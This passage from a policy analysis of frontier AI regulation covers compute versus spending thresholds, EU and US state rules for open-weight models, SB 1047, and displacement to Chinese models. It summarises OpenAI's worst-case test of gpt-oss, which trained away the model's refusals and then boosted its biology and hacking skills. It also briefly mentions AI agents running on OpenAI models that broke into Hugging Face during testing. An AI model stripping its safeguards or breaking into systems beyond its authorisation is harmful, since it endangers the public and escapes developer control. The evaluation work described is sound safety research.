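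The companies' political record is also mixed. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI supported four California bills in September, including ones on independent evaluation and standards for auditors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was personally funding Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. He would have little reason to do that if he thought every new rule strengthened OpenAI's position, although his personal donations don't establish the company's motives.

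The changes to New York's law also do not look like an attempt to burden challengers. The final text has lower penalties for the leading developers, does not require outside evaluation, and uses a revenue test that exempts some heavy spenders from the main duties. If the industry influenced these changes, it mostly won lighter rules for everyone. Regulatory capture may therefore produce weak duties for the leaders more often than strict duties for startups.

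The standards that regulators write later may matter more than the thresholds. A law can exempt every startup and still favour the leading developers over a challenger if the leaders' staff design the tests, or if only the leaders know what officials expect. The White House's voluntary testing framework carries this second risk because it is secret, and Stanciuc notes that the companies that have read its rules are the incumbents. Publishing the requirements, except for dangerous details, would help a challenger more than a small cut in audit fees.

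### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of each model above a computing threshold. A measure such as total yearly spending on AI research and development would determine whether a company was covered. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole, not only its individual loans.

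Training computation has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Developers get better results by letting a model use more computation while it works, and new training methods can improve a model without a much larger training run. Many risks come from how a company behaves. An auditor who looks at one finished model may miss weak security around its weights, or a dangerous model that only employees use.

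Under a spending test, small companies would not have to count operations or worry that one ambitious training run would bring them under the law. The test would cover a laboratory that spends $4 billion a year and has no revenue, and companies would gain nothing by stopping a run just below 10²⁶ operations. They might try to reclassify some of their spending instead, but the FRONTIER Act's definition limits this by including training, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for them.

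Any spending threshold below $2 billion a year would still cover the hypothetical challenger, so this approach does not end the dispute about well-funded newcomers. It could make the burden easier to plan for, because a company sets its spending in its budget. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, the challenger's investors would know when they approved the budget that they also had to pay for an audit.

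The American state laws already combine both approaches, using computing to identify models and revenue to identify large companies. The EU's main test depends only on the model. Anthropic's framework comes closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea about spending but keeps a computing threshold.

A test based only on spending could miss a future company that builds a model with dangerous hacking abilities on a budget far below any reasonable threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that company would also cover many harmless ones. Letting a regulator designate a particular developer or model, as the European Commission can, would be more precise. To keep this power from being used unfairly against newcomers, the law would need to require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal.

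## How the rules affect open-weight developers

A developer that publishes weights can no longer fix a safeguard or withdraw the model if a safety check turns out to be wrong, so it has to judge before release how other people could modify and use the model.

The same check is more demanding for an open-weight release. For a served model, a tester can measure how often filters and refusals stop a dangerous request, because every customer faces them. For an open-weight model, the tester has to remove the refusals and then try to make the model more dangerous, as a skilled criminal might. The result also has to stay valid for years. When AISI gave models more tokens for its hacking tasks, the best ones could handle tasks several times longer, with no change to their weights. If someone finds a similar improvement after release, the developer of a served model can tighten its safeguards, but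 nobody can do that for every copy of an open-weight model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a detailed test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious parties could increase the models' harmful abilities, so an assessment should cover a reasonable range of the changes they could make.

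In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified the larger model as an attacker might. They first trained it to comply with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell almost to zero while it kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and ran the tests that help OpenAI decide whether a model has reached the company's "High" level of danger. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from High in that area.

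OpenAI compared the result with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The comparison with the open-weight models showed how much a new release would add to what people could already download.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and scored lower than o3 on the rest. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on hacking, and no model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints.

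OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier.

The team gave the extra training only to gpt-oss. The other open-weight models would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do. The tests may also have understated gpt-oss's own worst case, because the team had limited training data and used simple supporting software, and an attacker might restore dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

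Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If ten successive releases each score 3 points more than the one before, none looks like a large step, but the tenth is 30 points above the starting point. A regulator would therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

#### METR's review

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts eight, including five of the urgent ones, and considers the other urgent one only partly addressed.

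The sixth recommendation asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can read the scores without knowing which score would have stopped the release.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI before publishing it. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

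### Whether a smaller developer could repeat the test

The table compares what OpenAI used with what a university or small company could probably obtain.

| What the test needed | What OpenAI had | What a smaller developer could get |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Five authors, and eight colleagues whom they thank for particular tasks | Some of the skills, but rarely machine learning, biology and security together |
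| Training tools | The system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models | Public tools, which may bring out less of a model's ability |
| Computing | Enough to imitate an attacker with a budget of at least $1 million | Affordable for a well-funded startup, difficult for most universities |
| Open-weight comparison models | Models from three Chinese developers | The same models, free to download |
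| Closed comparison model | A version of o3 that did not refuse | Only the public version, unless a competitor helped |
| Biology tests | Private questions, a panel of 12 experts with doctorates, and SecureBio's help | Mainly public questions, unless a specialist organisation helped |

The $1 million is the low end of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for the attacker. They do not give the cost of the test itself, but a developer that spends much less than the attacker may miss what the attacker could achieve. One million dollars would be 5% of the invented startup's $20 million annual AI budget and 0.05% of the invented challenger's. Staff would be an additional cost, about €460,000 for 13 people working for a month at the top salary that The Future Society assumed.

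A cheaper test might have found most of the danger in this case. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the web browser, and their special training in hacking hardly helped. A small developer could remove refusals and add a browser, then skip much of the rest. But OpenAI had to run the expensive training to learn that it added little, and a later model might respond to the same training very differently.

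Many small developers can also run an easier check, which compares their model with existing open-weight models on dangerous tasks. A few weeks of ordinary testing could show that a university's model is far weaker, even with its refusals removed, so an attacker would have no reason to choose it. This check is not enough for a specialised model. A laboratory that trains a modest model on data about viruses might produce the best open-weight model in that dangerous subject, and it would need a full test in that subject however small its budget.

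#### An outside body

An outside organisation could run the whole test if the developer gave it the weights before release. The organisation would need computers secure enough to hold a deliberately dangerous model. The fixed costs would then be spread across many releases. If experts, private questions and secure computers cost $10 million a year, and each model added $1 million, testing 20 models a year would cost $1.5 million per model.

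A shared laboratory could also make fairer comparisons. OpenAI did not have the capacity to give every rival model the extra training it gave gpt-oss. A shared laboratory could keep the modified version of each model it tests and compare the next model with it. Outsiders did only parts of the work for gpt-oss.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can test the model without the developer's permission. In a November progress report, METR (2025) lists capability evaluations of both gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Defenders can take warning from those results, but they come too late to prevent a release. Testing before publication requires the developer's consent or a legal duty to allow it. Governments would probably have to pay for universities' tests, because universities earn nothing from free downloads. Waiting in a queue for testing would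 also harm developers, because an open-weight model may lead its field for only a few months.

### Which duties reach which developers

Open-weight developers range from some of the world's largest companies to individuals who adapt a model at home. The table shows how the laws and the FRONTIER Act bill apply to four groups of these developers.

| Who releases the weights | EU AI Act | American state laws and the FRONTIER Act |
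|---|---|---|
| Large companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba | Systemic-risk duties for any model above 10²⁵ operations | Safety frameworks and outside audits, but only for models above 10²⁶ |
| Funded startups, such as Mistral and Moonshot | The same duties above 10²⁵; fewer documents below it if the licence qualifies | Basic reports above 10²⁶; a yearly audit under the bill once revenue and spending are high enough |
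| Nonprofits and universities, such as the Allen Institute for AI | Usually a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Usually nothing |
| People who modify existing models | Nothing, unless the change is very large | Usually nothing |

A large company's smaller releases can fall outside the American rules. The FRONTIER Act would require the company's safety framework to cover each frontier model, meaning each model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework would not have to mention a separate open-weight model trained with a tenth of that.

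#### Europe's open-source exemption

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers of some open models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because weights reveal little about either.

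To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one like Meta's Llama licences, which require companies with a very large number of users to ask for separate permission. A developer may forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate.

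The developer also can't charge for the model. It can sell optional support or a premium version, so a startup that gives away its weights and sells a hosted version can still qualify for the exemption. A developer loses the exemption if people can use the model only on its own website and must pay or watch advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, with a narrow exception for security.

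The exemption saves small developers some documentation, but it ends when a model presents systemic risk. According to the European Commission's summary, developers of such models must comply with all the obligations, whether or not the model is open. They have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and then evaluate it and reduce its risks.

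#### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other.

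Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, the threshold for that model is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. An attacker with $1 million could buy roughly 6 × 10²³, assuming that a chip costs $2.50 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A modification using all of that would take about a tenth of the compute used in the original training, which is well below the threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

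A modifier who passes the test has to document only the change and the new data. But if the original model presented systemic risk, the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little. A criminal would ignore a documentation duty anyway. A well-meaning biology company that retrains an open model and publishes the result is a more difficult case. METR notes that OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with limited resources, and so left out this possibility. The company might use too little computing to have its own duties under European rules, in which case nobody would be required to check the new model.

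The Commission set the threshold at a third because it thinks the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer of a systemic-risk model should foresee how smaller ones will change it, which is a good legal reason to run a test like OpenAI's. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

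#### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

The three American state laws do not appear to exempt open weights or to add special duties for them. Under California's act, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so a developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must issue the same report as one that sells access. The act covers only developers that use that much computing themselves, which leaves out almost everyone who adapts a finished model.

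Differences between state laws matter more to developers who publish weights than to companies that sell access to their models. A company that sells access could refuse customers in one state while it resolved a dispute there, but anyone in the country can download published weights. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the July bill's ban on overlapping state duties. Under Trahan's later revision, an open-weight developer would have to plan for the strictest state law.

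The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July lists publishing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new risk assessment. A company that had sold access to a frontier model for a year would have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. The bill does not require the company to test the model by training it for harm, as OpenAI did, although later rules could require more.

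One definition in the bill could weaken half of OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss. It lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people can get elsewhere, but only if they can get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so dangerous answers from another company's open-weight model would not count. But another clause covers help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could still argue that a rival's downloadable model makes the help public.

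The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders would also apply to modified copies of a model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs or weights. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. It could stop the developer from offering more downloads, though it would probably not bind a stranger who already had the weights and worked alone.

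#### SB 1047 and derivative models

California's legislature tried a broader approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that somebody else had trained further. The developer's safety plan would also have had to explain how its tests assessed the risk from later modifications.

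A modifier would have become responsible for a new model only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Otherwise, the modified model would have remained a derivative of the original. For an original trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, the computing threshold would have been 30% of the original computing, close to the Commission's one-third test. For one trained with 5 × 10²⁶, it would have been only 6%.

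Open-weight developers objected that they could not foresee or control everything strangers did with their models. California's legislature partly addressed this objection by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The bill kept its duty of care, which would have been very difficult to meet for a powerful open-weight model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. The state's 2025 act dropped the rules on derivative models.

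SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for a real danger that they were best placed to study before release. Its weakness was that "reasonable care" didn't specify how much further training a developer had to test against. A rule could avoid that uncertainty by defining the attacker, for instance as a skilled team with $1 million of computing, and by protecting developers that ran the test properly and reported the results.

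### Independence and irreversible release

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for open weights. When users lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot now compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at lower prices.

Someone with a copy of today's model still depends on its developer for the next one. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reports that a proposal in Beijing for new export controls has worried startups and research institutions around the world that rely on Chinese models. She thinks China is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now.

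The case against careless release has also become stronger. Open-weight models are now only months behind closed models that can find thousands of serious flaws, and the review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that few open-weight developers test their models thoroughly.

Keeping weights private does not by itself prevent harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models while the company was testing them. But OpenAI could pause those models afterwards, which it could not have done with copies on other people's computers.

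This difference should decide how much testing a release needs. If a regulator delays a harmless model by two months, its users lose two months of benefit, but if a developer publishes weights that can help someone start an epidemic, nobody can retrieve them later. That justifies a demanding test for a model likely to lead all other open models in a dangerous ability, but not for a university's model that is weaker than ten others already on Hugging Face.

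### Foreign releases

An American rule has much less effect if people can download an equally capable foreign model. The displacement argument is that the rule makes American developers delay or cancel open-weight releases, their users move to Chinese models, and misuse continues or increases. Hedlin warns that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found Chinese models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones. It also reports that several write less secure code for some users. If so, users who switch may face more danger.

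Frontier AI laws can explain very little of the move to Chinese models so far. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, but California's act applied for only the last two months of that period, and New York's and Illinois's acts had not yet taken effect. Europe's rules began in August 2025, but they apply to both Chinese and American developers. The Manhattan Institute itself attributes the popularity of Chinese models mainly to price and the irregular timing of American releases.

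A rule could reduce total misuse even if many users switched to another model. Suppose an American model has 100,000 users, and 2 in every 10,000 misuse it, which makes 20 cases. A new rule cuts that rate to 1 in 10,000, while the rate on a Chinese alternative is 3 in 10,000. Total misuse falls as long as fewer than half of the users switch. But people who intend harm have the most reason to switch. If all 20 of them did, the rule would prevent no misuse, even if everyone else stayed.

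To show displacement, researchers would need evidence for each step:

- Developers' internal records could show that a particular duty, and not a weak model or a commercial decision, had delayed or stopped a release.
- Download counts and hosting companies' usage figures could show where users went. Researchers would have to compare models just above and below a legal threshold, and allow for differences in price and quality.
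- Incident reports could show whether attackers had changed models and whether harm had fallen.

Download counts alone are weak evidence, since one company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated system may download it every day. No published study appears to have followed all three steps. New York's and Illinois's laws, which take effect in January 2027, could allow a useful before-and-after comparison, though few open-weight models are likely to exceed their threshold.

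#### Replies to the displacement argument

A law can cover every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a Chinese developer normally counts as the provider if another company builds the developer's model into a product for EU customers. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the other company becomes the provider, so regulators have somebody within reach to hold responsible. This works for a hospital's software supplier but not for a criminal who downloads the weights privately. The United States doesn't cover Chinese open-weight models even when ordinary businesses use them, since the White House's voluntary tests leave them out.

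Foreign models are also a poor substitute when a new American model would be well ahead of everything already available. If no Chinese developer can match it for five months, a check that stops its release gives defenders five months to prepare. The objection that users will switch to foreign models is much stronger against checks on models that only equal what people can already download.

China may also restrict its own releases. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that Chinese regulation could change soon. The same month, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI but also for "security and controllability", and Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. American legislators shouldn't assume either that China will restrict its releases or that an unrestricted Chinese alternative will always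 exist.

Governments could also reduce displacement by making the check cheaper. If a public laboratory tested American open-weight models free of charge and within a fixed time, developers would have less reason to cancel a release, and users would have a tested alternative to Chinese models. The laboratory could also test Chinese models as soon as their developers published the weights. Although it could not recall a dangerous model, it could warn hospitals, banks and software maintainers about what attackers could now do.
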